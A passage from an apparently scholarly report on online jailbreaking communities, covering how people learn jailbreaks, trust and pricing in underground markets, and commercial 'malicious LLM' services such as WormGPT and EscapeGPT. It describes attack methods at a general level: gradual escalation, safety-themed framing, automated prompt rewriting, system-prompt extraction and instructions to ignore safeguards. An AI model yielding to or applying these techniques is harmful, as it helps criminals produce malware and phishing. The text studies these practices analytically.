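Dupont and colleagues raise a different objection, that social learning research mostly studies whether a person offends or conforms. They argue that this approach suits fairly stable kinds of crime, such as street crime, but is less useful for cybercrime, where attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. The objection applies strongly to jailbreaking, because a technique someone learned from a friend in January may no longer work by June.

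### How hackers learn

Surveys of online offending mostly support social learning theory. In *Social Learning and Cyber-Deviance*, Holt, Burruss and Bossler (2010) tested the whole social learning process, whereas recent research had tested only parts of it. They treated social learning as a single underlying factor reflected in each of the theory's parts, and found that it explained much of the variation in online rule-breaking.

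People seem to learn from others online as well as in person. *Cybercrime, Differential Association, and Self-Control* (2021) reports a survey of 1,109 people in which both online and offline social learning were associated with more self-reported cyber-offending. Low self-control was too, and the combination of social learning and low self-control had an additional effect. *Virtual peer effects in social learning theory*, a study of college students, suggests that friends known only online may matter as much as friends met face to face.

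All these results are correlations from before ChatGPT. People who already want to hack probably look for others who do, and that alone would produce a correlation between having hacker friends and hacking. A survey that asks about friends and offences at the same time can't show which came first.

Case evidence can help show the order of events. *Crime from the keyboard* (Hutchings, 2014) uses court documents and interviews with offenders and police officers to examine how people get started in computer crime, offend together and pass on knowledge. The UK's National Crime Agency reports that young offenders frequently learn to use cybercrime tools from video sites before they talk to anyone on a forum. Social networks then give them a place to learn and a motive to continue. This only partly fits Sutherland's account, because the first lesson comes from a stranger's video and personal contact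 comes later.

People may not all learn in the same way, however. Hutchings, in *Cybercrime trajectories*, describes cybercrime offenders as "a disparate set".

If people learn through groups, those outside them will miss some of the teaching. The National Crime Agency says women and girls make up about 40% of gamers in the UK but less than 1% of those referred to its cybercrime prevention work. Inie and colleagues also found few women among jailbreakers, and suggested that women may be less interested in tinkering with technology. Unwelcoming communities could be another reason, and the researchers' interviews aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

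Hackers call people who run tools they don't understand "skids", from "script kiddies". Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe the skids of the 1990s as apprentices who started with other people's tools and gradually developed their own skills. Later, sellers began to offer cybercrime as a service, and a beginner could remain a customer indefinitely. Someone who pastes a jailbreak could be either an apprentice or a customer, and it may not become clear which until the prompt stops working and they either try to fix it or look for another.

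### What people can do without a teacher

To judge how much jailbreakers learn from each other, it helps to know how well people do alone. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the 92 participants saw no example jailbreaks and were told not to communicate with each other.

The researchers recruited people through social media and word of mouth, and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They called the 46 people who answered 5 or lower novices and the other 46 experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made four groups of 23. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible, with as many attempts as they liked. Raters then scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

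Experts were more likely than novices to reach a score of 2 or 3 and to succeed several times. Some novices got only refusals, but many others succeeded without any teaching.

Of the 46 novices, 39 simply asked for the story, as did 11 of the experts, and this never worked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. Most of the experts (41) imitated jailbreaks they already knew, often reusing the same key words and character names.

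Novices who got past this stage had to invent something, and their ideas were more varied than the experts'. Some presented the request as a way of keeping people safe, and everyone who did so got at least one detailed answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that novices were more original because they had fewer existing examples in mind. Learning from a community gives people a better starting point, but if this explanation is right, it may also lead them all to try the same few things.

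After the experiment, one participant suggested moving gradually from an innocent question to the forbidden one. Yu and colleagues tried this briefly, and the model refused partway through. Yet the gradual method that Microsoft publicised in April 2024 uses the same idea, and it worked. The tests may have differed in other ways, but knowing the idea doesn't seem to have been enough. Much probably depends on which steps to take and when, which a one-sentence description leaves out.

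The experiment shows that a beginner could jailbreak a model without a teacher, at least when the model was GPT-3.5 and the request was fairly mild. It provides less evidence about how the experts got their advantage. They might have learned from a community, practised alone or had more aptitude, and they rated their own expertise. The researchers also told participants to keep each query to a single conversation, which left little room for slower methods that may take more skill.

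### What jailbreakers learn from each other

Inie and colleagues' interviewees gave other people much of the credit for what they learned. One compared group chats to improvised comedy, in which people take up an idea and "mess around with the same idea over and over". Some collected other people's examples and published them with notes on what to look for, which teach readers more than the prompts alone would. Another interviewee challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers from a chatbot, so some of this learning happens offline.

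Even professionals learned from hobbyists. One interviewee's team first tried an academic framework for attacking AI systems. When they moved to other systems, they started over and "did what literally every Twitter user has been doing", trying things out and building a new set of tools.

The interviews fit other parts of social learning theory. One interviewee said "who cares, right?" about a rude answer that nobody else would see, but objected to attacks that affected other people. Akers calls this kind of view about when an act is acceptable a "definition". Reinforcement was overwhelmingly positive. Only one interviewee mentioned negative feedback on what they had posted, and it had happened once.

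However, the way Inie and colleagues found their interviewees probably exaggerates the role of the community. They began with the people most active in online discussions, then asked each one to suggest others. They were therefore very unlikely to find someone who had learned alone and never posted.

Members of underground forums teach each other less. Dupont and colleagues saw them share explanations of general principles, from which readers could learn some skill, and ready-made prompts, from which they could learn very little. But the forums bring together people with very different levels of knowledge. The researchers rated 40% of the AI threads they studied as low in technical expertise and 32% as high, and they note that a single thread could include both beginners and experts.

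The academic papers that members repost could be better teaching material than a prompt, since a paper usually explains why a method works and where it fails. According to Dupont and colleagues, members also discuss in some posts how the methods might apply to cybercrime. But the one example the researchers quote is just a title and a link, which doesn't show that members learn to use the research.

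Some forum members compare jailbreaking to a skill they already value, social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Late in 2025, one told others that jailbreaking was "just social engineering except its AI". (Hughes and colleagues altered their quotations to protect members' identities, so the original wording was probably different.) Hughes and colleagues think the comparison helps fit a new technology into the forum's existing culture, and that members may be applying their old skills to it.

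The comparison could also explain why Yu and colleagues' novices did so well, since most people already know how to make an excuse or put a request in a sympathetic light. It is still unclear whether experienced social engineers are better at jailbreaking than anyone else. They may rely on reading a victim's reactions, and a chatbot doesn't react like a person.

Hughes and colleagues offer the broadest recent view of learning on these forums. They collected nearly 98,000 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, studied about 3,200 of them closely, and then added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026. Members often asked for jailbreaks and shared them, but rarely discussed how to write prompts for other purposes. The researchers found nothing like the collaboration on prompts in AI image and music communities. They note that prompting advice goes out of date quickly as models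 change, which would make careful guides less worth writing.

Written instructions may also be getting harder to follow. In 2023, a beginner could paste a block of text. From late 2024, members complained that working jailbreaks were difficult to find, and by 2026 the ones they posted were more elaborate. One from that spring required specialist software, so it would be of little use to someone who couldn't set that up.

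Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join. They acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube, and closed groups may teach their members much more.

### Whether AI can replace the teacher

From the beginning, people have used chatbots to help with jailbreaking. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed would show the model an unsatisfactory answer and ask how to word the request to get what they wanted. This is a kind of teaching, since the user gets advice they can reuse.

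Yu and colleagues tested whether such help makes a difference by comparing the 46 participants who could use ChatGPT with the 46 who couldn't. The best scores in the two groups didn't differ significantly, though with groups of this size the test could have missed a modest benefit. Nine people asked ChatGPT outright for a complete jailbreak and it refused, while those who asked for help with only part of the prompt had more success.

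Automating the process had a much larger effect. Yu and colleagues built a system in which one model rewrote a failed prompt and another rated how harmful the resulting answer was, repeating this up to 100 times. They gave it 766 of the participants' failed attempts, and it turned 729 (95%) into successful ones. The other 37 were all very short and simple.

That comparison between people and software is unfair. The 766 failures amount to about eight per participant, and few people would revise each one 100 times. The system also depended on human knowledge, because the researchers chose what kinds of changes it should make by studying prompts that people had written. Inie and colleagues mention another automatic tool that drew on human knowledge, in this case a catalogue of persuasion techniques from the social sciences, and it outperformed tools based on algorithms.

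The 95% figure applies to one request on GPT-3.5. Models have since become much better at writing prompts and harder to jailbreak, so the rate today could be very different.

A user whose copied jailbreak stops working after a fix could recover with a tool that keeps rewriting prompts until one works. They wouldn't need a teacher or any understanding of how jailbreaks work. But they wouldn't have learned the skill, so they would depend on the tool as they once depended on Reddit.

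So far, AI doesn't seem to have replaced other people on the open forums. Members were still exchanging jailbreaks in 2026, and Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued the company and shared identity as much as the knowledge. One member, annoyed by AI-written replies, said they came to the forum "for human interaction". Such replies could damage human teaching more than any automatic jailbreaker could. Some members post long AI-written explanations of basic topics to build a reputation, which makes it harder for beginners to find someone who knows the subject.

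Neither Yu and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues compared people who learned from other people with people who learned from AI. In a good experiment, one group of beginners would learn from a jailbreaking community and another from an AI assistant, then both would try to jailbreak a different model without help. Those who could still write a working jailbreak would have learned a skill.

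## How reputation and trust work among jailbreakers

People who get jailbreaks from strangers have to decide which strangers to trust. A prompt that works can look just like one that OpenAI blocked last month or one that never worked, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to try them. Testing a free prompt takes a minute or two. But a seller won't show the text before payment, because a buyer who has read it no longer needs to pay.

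### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of problem in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their car is a bad one, or "lemon", but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars would lose money at that price, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them too.

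This can stop trade even when everyone could gain from it. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, illustrate this with goods whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The owner of an item of quality q will sell for any price above q, and a buyer who knew its quality would pay up to 1.5q. At a price p, only items of quality below p are for sale, and their average quality is p/2. Buyers will therefore pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. Since this is below the asking price whatever p is, nobody buys anything.

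A simpler version fits jailbreaks. Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $100 to a buyer and costs an honest seller $40 to produce, mostly in the value of their time. Cheats sell worthless text that costs them nothing. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they should pay no more than $100 times the share of sellers who are honest. Honest sellers need at least $40, so they can trade only if at least 40% of sellers are honest. If 60% are honest, any price between $40 and $60 suits both sides. If 30% are honest, buyers offer at most $30, so the honest sellers leave and only cheats remain.

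Dishonest sellers raise buyers' costs even when the market survives. If half the sellers are honest and a jailbreak's price is $45, buyers pay for two on average to get one that works, so each working jailbreak costs them $90. Herley and Florêncio call this extra cost the "ripper tax", from the criminals' word for someone who takes the money and doesn't deliver.

The 40% threshold assumes that the seller spends $40 on every sale, but copying a prompt is free. A seller who expects ten buyers therefore needs only $4 from each, and trade could survive with as few as 4% honest sellers. However, a jailbreak probably won't last as long if more people use it, so it is worth less to each of them. The buyer has to guess how many copies are already in use, which the seller knows. Herley and Florêncio point out the same problem with stolen bank logins, since a thief can sell one login to several people,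 who then compete to empty the account.

Herley and Florêncio applied the lemons argument to criminal markets on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old system of text chat rooms. Sellers there asked between $0.50 and $12 for stolen credit card numbers, some with thousands of dollars available. Such low prices make sense if banks stop most fraud and buyers expect many offers to be fake. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a basic arithmetic check that every real number passes. The channel's commands for checking cards didn't work as advertised and may have been a way for the administrator to steal the numbers.

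This evidence is indirect. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale, so they couldn't measure how many sellers were cheats. Later research on card markets supports one prediction of the model. According to The Register's *Credit card thieves setting up safe seller certifications* (2014), Thomas Holt and two colleagues found that stolen cards were cheaper where the risk of a bogus sale was higher.

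Herley and Florêncio concluded that the underground economy has two tiers. Criminals with reliable partners trade with one another and avoid the "ripper tax", the losses caused by cheats. Newcomers and people without connections trade in open markets, where the cheats operate. If jailbreak sales work the same way, a buyer would have reason to wonder why the seller of a publicly advertised jailbreak hasn't sold it to somebody they know.

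### How underground forums limit cheating

Criminals can't sue a seller who cheats them, so forums have developed their own remedies. Lusthaus (2025) treats reputation and enforcement as the means by which the digital underground governs itself. Most of the common remedies would work less well for a jailbreak than for other goods:

| Remedy | How it works | Problem with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
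| Feedback scores | Buyers rate sellers after a deal | The ratings may date from before the jailbreak stopped working |
| Vouching | Another member says the seller is honest | That member may have used it on a different model |
| Escrow | A third party holds the money until the buyer is satisfied | The buyer can copy the prompt and then say it failed |
| Entry checks | New members need a sponsor or pay a fee | An honest member can still sell a jailbreak that is about to fail |
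| Bans | Administrators expel cheats | Cheats can come back under another name |

Whether a remedy works depends largely on how hard it is to fake. The sociologist Diego Gambetta studied the signals criminals deliberately display to show that they are reliable. A signal is convincing if it would be difficult or expensive for a cheat to produce. Two years of satisfied customers would be a convincing signal, unlike one IRC seller's promise that "you can trust me 100%".

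In *Criminals and signals* (2016), Décary-Hétu and Leppänen used Gambetta's signalling theory to predict how well criminals did on a forum for stolen card data. Those who were best at sending and reading signals could expect higher rewards, though they may also have been better criminals in other ways. In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (2024), Cuevas and Christin studied eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2023 and found that reputation scores, though crude, helped identify sellers who might be dishonest.

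These findings come from markets in other goods. *An analysis of underground forums* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) examined six forums where online payments, credit cards and game accounts were among the most traded items. Buyers can't fully check these goods or jailbreaks in advance, but a jailbreak may also stop working for every buyer on the same day. An honest seller with a perfect score could then have nothing useful to sell.

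Ratings also have weaknesses that would carry over to jailbreaks. *The ecology of trust among hackers* (Dupont, Côté and colleagues, 2016) analysed 449,478 ratings from the largest hacking forum, covering 29,985 members over 27 months. Only 2.4% of members took part in 75% of the exchanges, so the system was little help in judging anyone else. Beginners were 2.81 times as likely as administrators to report good outcomes, perhaps because they were easier to please or less willing to complain. The ratings also didn't stop trust from declining as the forum grew quickly.

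Reputation scores from different forums aren't comparable. The security company Searchlight Cyber contrasts a forum with about 4.5 million registered users, where members with upgraded accounts can give someone up to six points at once, with a forum of about 62,000, where the limit is one point per post. Escrow can also be used to cheat people. ReliaQuest's *Why do users get banned from cybercriminal forums* describes a seller who posed as the forum's own escrow service in private messages. The forum's arbitrator banned the seller after the victim complained.

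Telegram offers weaker protection than forums do. In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy* (2025), Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal communities. They found 11 kinds of trust mechanism, compared with the 28 that earlier research had found on forums. Negative feedback was rare. Among the communities that dealt in tools for cyberattacks, a single one accounted for more than 99% of the vouching.

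Ricaldi and colleagues also checked a sample of messages by hand and found 0.70 trust signals per message offering something for money, compared with 0.09 per message in the rest. People who give things away have less need to prove themselves, which probably explains why jailbreak communities, where most prompts are free, have so few of these signals. The researchers couldn't establish whether any of the signals were truthful.

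Forum members who pay for help with AI use the usual protections, such as escrow. In one of the 2025 threads that Dupont and colleagues collected, someone offered $120 an hour, paid through escrow, for help finding and setting up an AI that would answer questions about illegal activity. Members were also suspicious of the "dark AI" products on sale, some of which were frauds.

### Comments and screenshots

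Readers of free jailbreaks rely mostly on other users' comments. Because comments are dated, a run of recent complaints can be a sign that a prompt has stopped working. A single complaint is weaker evidence, because even good jailbreaks often fail.

Suppose a working prompt succeeds 70% of the time and a blocked one 10% of the time, and a reader thinks a given prompt is equally likely to be either. One report of failure should lower the reader's estimate that the prompt works from 50% to 25%, because a blocked prompt fails three times as often (90% against 30%). Three independent reports of failure should lower it to about 4%. If the reader instead saw only one honest report of success, the estimate should rise from 50% to 88%.

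The calculation assumes that people report both good and bad results. If most people whose attempt fails move on without commenting, the comments will make the prompt look better than it is. People can also post false complaints. Herley and Florêncio note that cheats in criminal markets profit from slandering honest sellers, because it makes the cheats' own lack of a reputation less of a handicap. People have less to gain from this when the prompts are free.

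Screenshots are weaker evidence that a jailbreak works than they appear. Herley and Florêncio mention an IRC seller who posted a picture of a bank account showing a balance of $21,431.18, and point out that anyone could have altered the number. A picture of a chatbot's reply is just as easy to fake. Even a genuine one shows only that the jailbreak worked once. Someone who tries a prompt with a 10% success rate 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success to screenshot.

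A seller could offer better proof without revealing the prompt by letting the buyer choose a question the model would normally refuse, then sending the answer. But the answer might come from an uncensored open-weight model instead, and the test wouldn't show whether the jailbreak would still work next week.

### When the top-rated prompt stops working

Votes combine many people's experience into one number. JailbreakChat ranked its prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, and users could change their votes later. On June 9, 2023, the top-ranked prompt was "Dev Mode v2".

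That November, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues retested prompts on it and found that 71% now succeeded less than 10% of the time. The top prompts on JailbreakChat's list that month had probably earned most of their votes on older versions of the model, so their rank was weak evidence that they still worked.

Ranking by net votes is slow to demote a jailbreak prompt that has stopped working. Suppose the top prompt has 900 net votes when it stops working, and the next one has 600. If 30 people try the top prompt each day and all vote it down, it will lose its lead in ten days. If only one in ten logs in and votes, it will take 100 days. People who upvoted the prompt when it worked could change their votes, but they have little reason to test it again.

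For their collection of dated jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues modelled how novice and experienced users choose prompts. In the model, novices picked each prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes. Experienced users picked prompts in proportion to how fast their net votes were rising, and never picked one whose votes were falling.

Consider​ing a hypothetical site with just two prompts makes the difference between novices and experienced users clear. One prompt is blocked and has 900 net votes, but its score has begun to fall. The other works and has 100 net votes, and it is gaining ten a day. Novices would pick the blocked prompt 90% of the time, and experienced users never would. Piet and colleagues gave the two kinds of user equal weight, so users would pick a prompt that no longer works 45% of the time. They didn't test whether real users behave like this, but in the model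 the same votes could mislead a beginner and still help someone who watches how they change.

A site could largely fix the problem by counting only the past week's votes, or by starting a new count whenever the model changes. But each count would then include fewer votes, so a few people could manipulate it more easily.

### Leaderboards and fame

Users vote on individual prompts, whereas leaderboard rank and fame belong to people. In a jailbreaking competition, the organisers can run each entry and rank the contestants by results, so nobody has to rely on the contestants' claims. A high rank is good evidence of skill at the competition's tasks on the models it used, but it doesn't show that a prompt the winner posted six months ago still works.

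Fame gives people a different reason to trust a jailbreaker. When someone as well known as Pliny the Liberator posts a jailbreak publicly, thousands of followers can test it within hours, and a fake would damage the poster's reputation far more than one post could improve it. A cheat on IRC, by contrast, could change nicknames and start again.

Few jailbreakers have much of a reputation to lose. Most of the accounts in Shen and colleagues' data shared only one jailbreak, so readers usually had no track record for the author and had to judge the prompt itself. A stranger can also easily put a famous jailbreaker's name on a worthless prompt.

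### Publishing a jailbreak or keeping it secret

Someone who discovers a new jailbreak can publish it for the credit or keep it secret so that it keeps working longer. The choice depends on how much they value the credit, how much use they would get from the jailbreak, and how likely someone else is to find it.

Suppose a jailbreak is worth $10 a day to its finder. If the finder keeps it secret, the AI company has a 1% chance of fixing it each day, so it would last 100 days on average. If publishing it would cut that to ten days, the finder would lose 90 days of use, worth $900. Publishing would make sense only if the credit were worth more than that to the finder.

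Now suppose there is also a 4% chance each day that somebody else will find the jailbreak and publish it. The secret then lasts only 20 days on average. Four times out of five, it ends because the other person publishes, which leaves ten more days of use, so the finder can expect 28 days in all. Publishing immediately now gives up only 18 days of use, worth $180. Waiting also risks losing the credit, which normally goes to whoever publishes first. Finders therefore have the most reason to hide the jailbreaks that others are least likely to think of.

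Hobbyists are probably the most likely to publish. They may have little use for a jailbreak once they have satisfied their curiosity, but posting it can bring them admiration or even a job. This fits well with the motives that jailbreakers gave Inie and colleagues. But if most people who share jailbreaks post only once, a lasting reputation can't be what motivates most of them. Some may just want to pass on something useful, or enjoy the replies to a single post.

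Secrecy makes more sense for people who use a jailbreak every day or make money from it. Dupont and colleagues suggest that members of cybercrime forums may withhold what they know to keep a competitive advantage, protect their status or avoid attention from the police and security firms. Concern for status can therefore favour secrecy as well as publication, because being the only person who can do something is impressive. This works best in a group whose members already trust one another, since strangers can't easily tell whether someone who claims to have a secret jailbreak is lying.

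Many people who find a jailbreak will share it with only a few others. How long it stays secret depends heavily on the size of the group. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking it in any week, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of a leak that week, and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. Discord users kept the "Anarchy" prompts off public sites for months, much longer than these odds would suggest, perhaps because they could all have lost the jailbreak if anyone leaked it.

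A jailbreaker can also publish some discoveries and hide others. Sellers on IRC often had to provide free samples to prove themselves, but a seller who shares a jailbreak prompt as a sample gives away the whole product. A sensible seller would therefore share an old or weak prompt and keep the best for paying customers. Hobbyists may also withhold discoveries, for other reasons, and even Pliny, who became famous for public jailbreaks, has withheld a technique.

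People who find jailbreaks can be offered money by either criminals or developers. In May 2025, one forum member offered to pay for a jailbreak of Claude. Another replied that one would be hard to find, since Claude's developer had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. A criminal buyer would have to compete with that price and persuade the finder that they would pay.

Nobody can count the jailbreaks that people have kept secret, so the large number of published prompts doesn't show that most finders publish.

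## How jailbreaks become products and services

A seller can run a jailbreak prompt on their own website and charge for the answers instead of selling the prompt's text. The customer types a plainly worded request, gets an answer that ChatGPT or Claude would have refused to give, and never sees the jailbreak.

This is a form of commodification, which means turning a skill into a standard product that buyers can use without having the skill. The evidence that this has already happened to jailbreaking is more mixed than advertisements suggest, partly because many of the products work badly and some sellers never deliver them.

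### Knowing what to buy

Researchers were studying the commodification of cybercrime well before ChatGPT. Commodification lets criminals replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy", as van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) put it in *Plug and Prey?*. A criminal who needs malware, a list of email addresses and a way to launder money can create each of these or buy it. Buying from strangers works best when competing offers are interchangeable, because a buyer whose seller disappears can easily switch to another. Software for one particular job isn't interchangeable, so criminals are more likely to write it themselves or commission it from someone they trust.

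Van Wegberg and colleagues measured how far cybercrime had been commodified, using 44,060 listings on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. From buyers' feedback, they estimated sales of at least $15 million, of which about $8 million came from things criminals would use in their business. About 93% of that $8 million was spent on "cash-out" goods, mainly stolen card details and ways of turning them into money. Malware brought in only about $58,000. They concluded that commodification was "spottier" than people had assumed, with growth only in some niches.

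The researchers also warn that their data would miss many subscriptions because these markets don't suit them. Because sellers of jailbreak products tend to prefer subscriptions, a repeat of the study today could easily undercount their sales.

### Renting instead of selling

A criminal who buys a copy of a malware program has to operate it and, once antivirus software starts to detect it, find a new version. Many developers now rent out access and do this work for their customers, an arrangement known as cybercrime as a service. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) reports that renting the control software for infostealers, programs that steal data from a victim's computer, cost $75 a week or $125 to $200 a month in 2022.

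Jailbreaks suit subscriptions well because they stop working so easily. On the markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, the typical listing for an exploit (a way to use a particular software flaw) lasted about ten days, while one for a remote-access tool lasted about 40. A jailbreak is more like an exploit, since the AI company can fix the weakness it depends on. Someone who buys a prompt outright risks being left with one that no longer works, but a subscriber can expect the seller to replace it.

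A subscription also reduces the problem of trust. The seller can offer a free trial without revealing the prompt, and a disappointed customer loses at most a month's fee. But the customer depends on a stranger who can probably read every request and may disappear. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* calls this kind of rental "hackbot as a service".

### From a free prompt to a subscription

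Jailbreak products differ mainly in how much of the work the user still has to do:

| Form | What the user gets | Who repairs it after a fix | Who pays for the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prompt | Text to paste into a chatbot | The user | The user, through their own account |
| Hosted character | A chatbot with the prompt already loaded | Its creator | Mostly the hosting site |
| Resold mainstream model | An account with the seller | The seller | The seller, who pays the AI company |
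| Open-weight service | An account with the seller | Nobody needs to, since the model's maker can't change it | The seller, who runs or rents servers |

A seller can turn a free prompt into a subscription without inventing anything. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) investigated EscapeGPT, a 2023 service that cost $64.98 a month. They extracted part of its hidden instructions, which resembled a jailbreak available for free on JailbreakChat. The service ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI already offered to the public. Customers were paying for convenience, and because they didn't know about JailbreakChat.

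Hosted characters appeared when some prompt-sharing sites, such as FlowGPT, began to supply the language model as well. A creator could attach a jailbreak to a model and publish the result as a character with a name and description, and visitors could chat with it immediately. Sellers also used such platforms. One kept a demonstration copy of its paid service on Poe, Quora's chatbot-hosting site, for at least three months in 2023, although this was against Poe's rules.

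The free characters on FlowGPT are a borderline case of commodification. They meet van Wegberg and colleagues' standard of interchangeability fairly well, since they take no skill to use and a user who loses a favourite can switch to another. A strict definition excludes them because nobody buys them, though users get the same thing a customer would have paid for.

Lin and colleagues found that malicious characters on FlowGPT had been used an average of 10,603 times, compared with 3,846 for a random sample of 100 others. A few very popular characters could account for much of that difference, and the figures don't show what people used the characters for. It still seems reasonable to treat the free characters as part of the market for jailbroken chatbots, because anyone who charges for one has to compete with them.

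### The Malla study

Lin and colleagues' study of "malicious LLM applications", or Mallas, is the most detailed account of this market, which it covers for 2023. Only 14 of the 212 Mallas in the study were commercial services. The other 198 were free characters, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

To find the commercial services, the researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for terms related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, of which 25 advertised a Malla. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number rose from 2 to 12 over July and August.

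The researchers then tried to obtain the products, always asking for a free copy first. Sellers gave them two, and they bought seven more. Three other services, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two best-known products, took their Bitcoin and sent nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious and refused to deal with them. They therefore received nothing for at least three of their ten payments. This directly measures the cheating that Herley and Florêncio could only infer on IRC, though the sample is very small.

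The researchers searched both sites by keyword for free characters and used a text classifier to pick out suspicious ones. They asked each one for malware, phishing emails and fake websites, sending each request three times, and counted a character as a Malla if even one reply was usable, which is a lenient test. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so some of the 198 characters may have passed with little help from their prompts.

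#### What ran underneath

The products whose workings the researchers could identify ran on eight language models. OpenAI made four of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003) and Anthropic made two (Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k). The other two were open-weight models derived from Meta's Llama family. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free characters.

In most cases the researchers could read the model's name in the source code, in network traffic or on the hosting page. For three services they trained a classifier to recognise each model's style, using 15,054 sample answers. The classifier covered only six candidate models, so it would have matched a service to one of them even if the real model was something else. But its results agreed with clues in the services' websites and traffic.

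The study also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, three from paid services and 179 from free characters. Many characters displayed their prompts openly. The researchers got nearly all the rest by getting the chatbots to repeat their instructions, which worked on 93% of the characters whose prompts they already knew. A rival could presumably have copied a hidden prompt the same way.

Some sellers didn't use a jailbreak. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed requests to Davinci-003 and Davinci-002, older OpenAI models that refused much less often than GPT-3.5. WolfGPT cost $150, though anyone with an OpenAI account could have sent the same requests to the same model.

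#### How good the products were

Lin and colleagues sent 31 malicious requests to each of the nine services they had obtained. They checked whether the malware compiled (turned into a program without errors), whether emails were readable and whether websites displayed properly. These are low standards, because malware can compile and still do nothing useful, and a readable email may not fool anyone.

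Even so, the share of malware requests that produced compilable code ranged from 5% for XXXGPT to 67% for EscapeGPT, though both used GPT-3.5. The two services that used Davinci-003, which needed no jailbreak, scored 57% and 65%. This suggests that a jailbreak's quality mattered a great deal when the model had safeguards to get past. But with so few services, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

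A harder test required code to attack specific known flaws. Of 125 replies, seven (5.6%) worked in a training program that imitates vulnerable software. Six came from XXXGPT, which did worst on the general malware test, so the rankings probably depend heavily on the task.

The free characters on FlowGPT weren't far behind the paid services. On average, 29% of their answers to malware requests compiled, compared with about 37% for the nine paid services, four of which did worse than the FlowGPT average. The comparison favors the free characters because the researchers had excluded any that never gave a usable answer. Even so, BadGPT, which cost $120 a month in 2023, produced worse malware than a typical free character.

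#### Prices and revenue

Prices ranged from a few dollars to $199 a month, and Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality, as one would expect from Akerlof's lemons argument.

The study contrasts these prices with $399 for a conventional computer worm on an underground forum. But the worm's buyer keeps a finished program, while two months of the most expensive chatbot would cost $398 and might produce nothing that works.

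The best revenue figure is for WormGPT. The researchers found two cryptocurrency addresses that received $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. They report that the payments matched the service's prices, but the averages look odd, at $992 for the 27 Bitcoin payments and only $27 for the 57 Ethereum payments. According to Enterprise Security Tech, WormGPT's plans ran from €60 a month to €5,000 for a private version, and it shut down in August after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its developer. Money was still arriving in September, so some of the income may have come from people who, like the researchers, paid and got nothing.

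### WormGPT's successors

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two new subscription services with that name, from October 2024 and February 2025. The security company Cato Networks tested both and found that the earlier one ran on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and the later one on xAI's Grok. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that the Grok version seemed to be a thin layer over the original model, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* concludes that repackaging an existing AI is cheap and that a good name helps sell it.

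Other sellers moved to open-weight models. Training a large model from scratch can cost tens of millions of dollars (Cato Networks, 2025), so sellers take a free one, remove its safeguards and add their own interface. Nytheon AI offered six such services in 2025, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. A few sellers claim to have trained their own models. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* covers one that charges $300 a month and makes the unverifiable promise that no outside company can see its customers' data.

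These services also compete with free alternatives. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. On three underground forums, they also saw experienced members giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT. This sharing of skills works against commercial sales, because a customer who learns to set up a model no longer needs the seller.

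The count of 11,598 includes general-purpose models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had more than 19 million downloads. Many of those downloads must have been for ordinary research or software development. A narrower count by the security company ThreatDown, reported by SiliconANGLE, found 6,644 models whose creators had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. These models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, though one person or automated system can download a model many times.

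The largest paying audience may not be interested in hacking. Lin and colleagues' 2025 study mentions an uncensored chatbot service, associated with erotic role-play, that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If only a tenth of all users paid that price, the service would have earned about $28,000 a month, roughly what WormGPT earned over its entire recorded lifetime.

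### Three services from 2026

#### Trim's scanning platform

In March 2026, someone calling themselves Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates the post to March 13, while Mascellino, reporting the same research, gives March 31. Trim presented the guide as a way to earn the forum's trust, then offered a product there on June 21.

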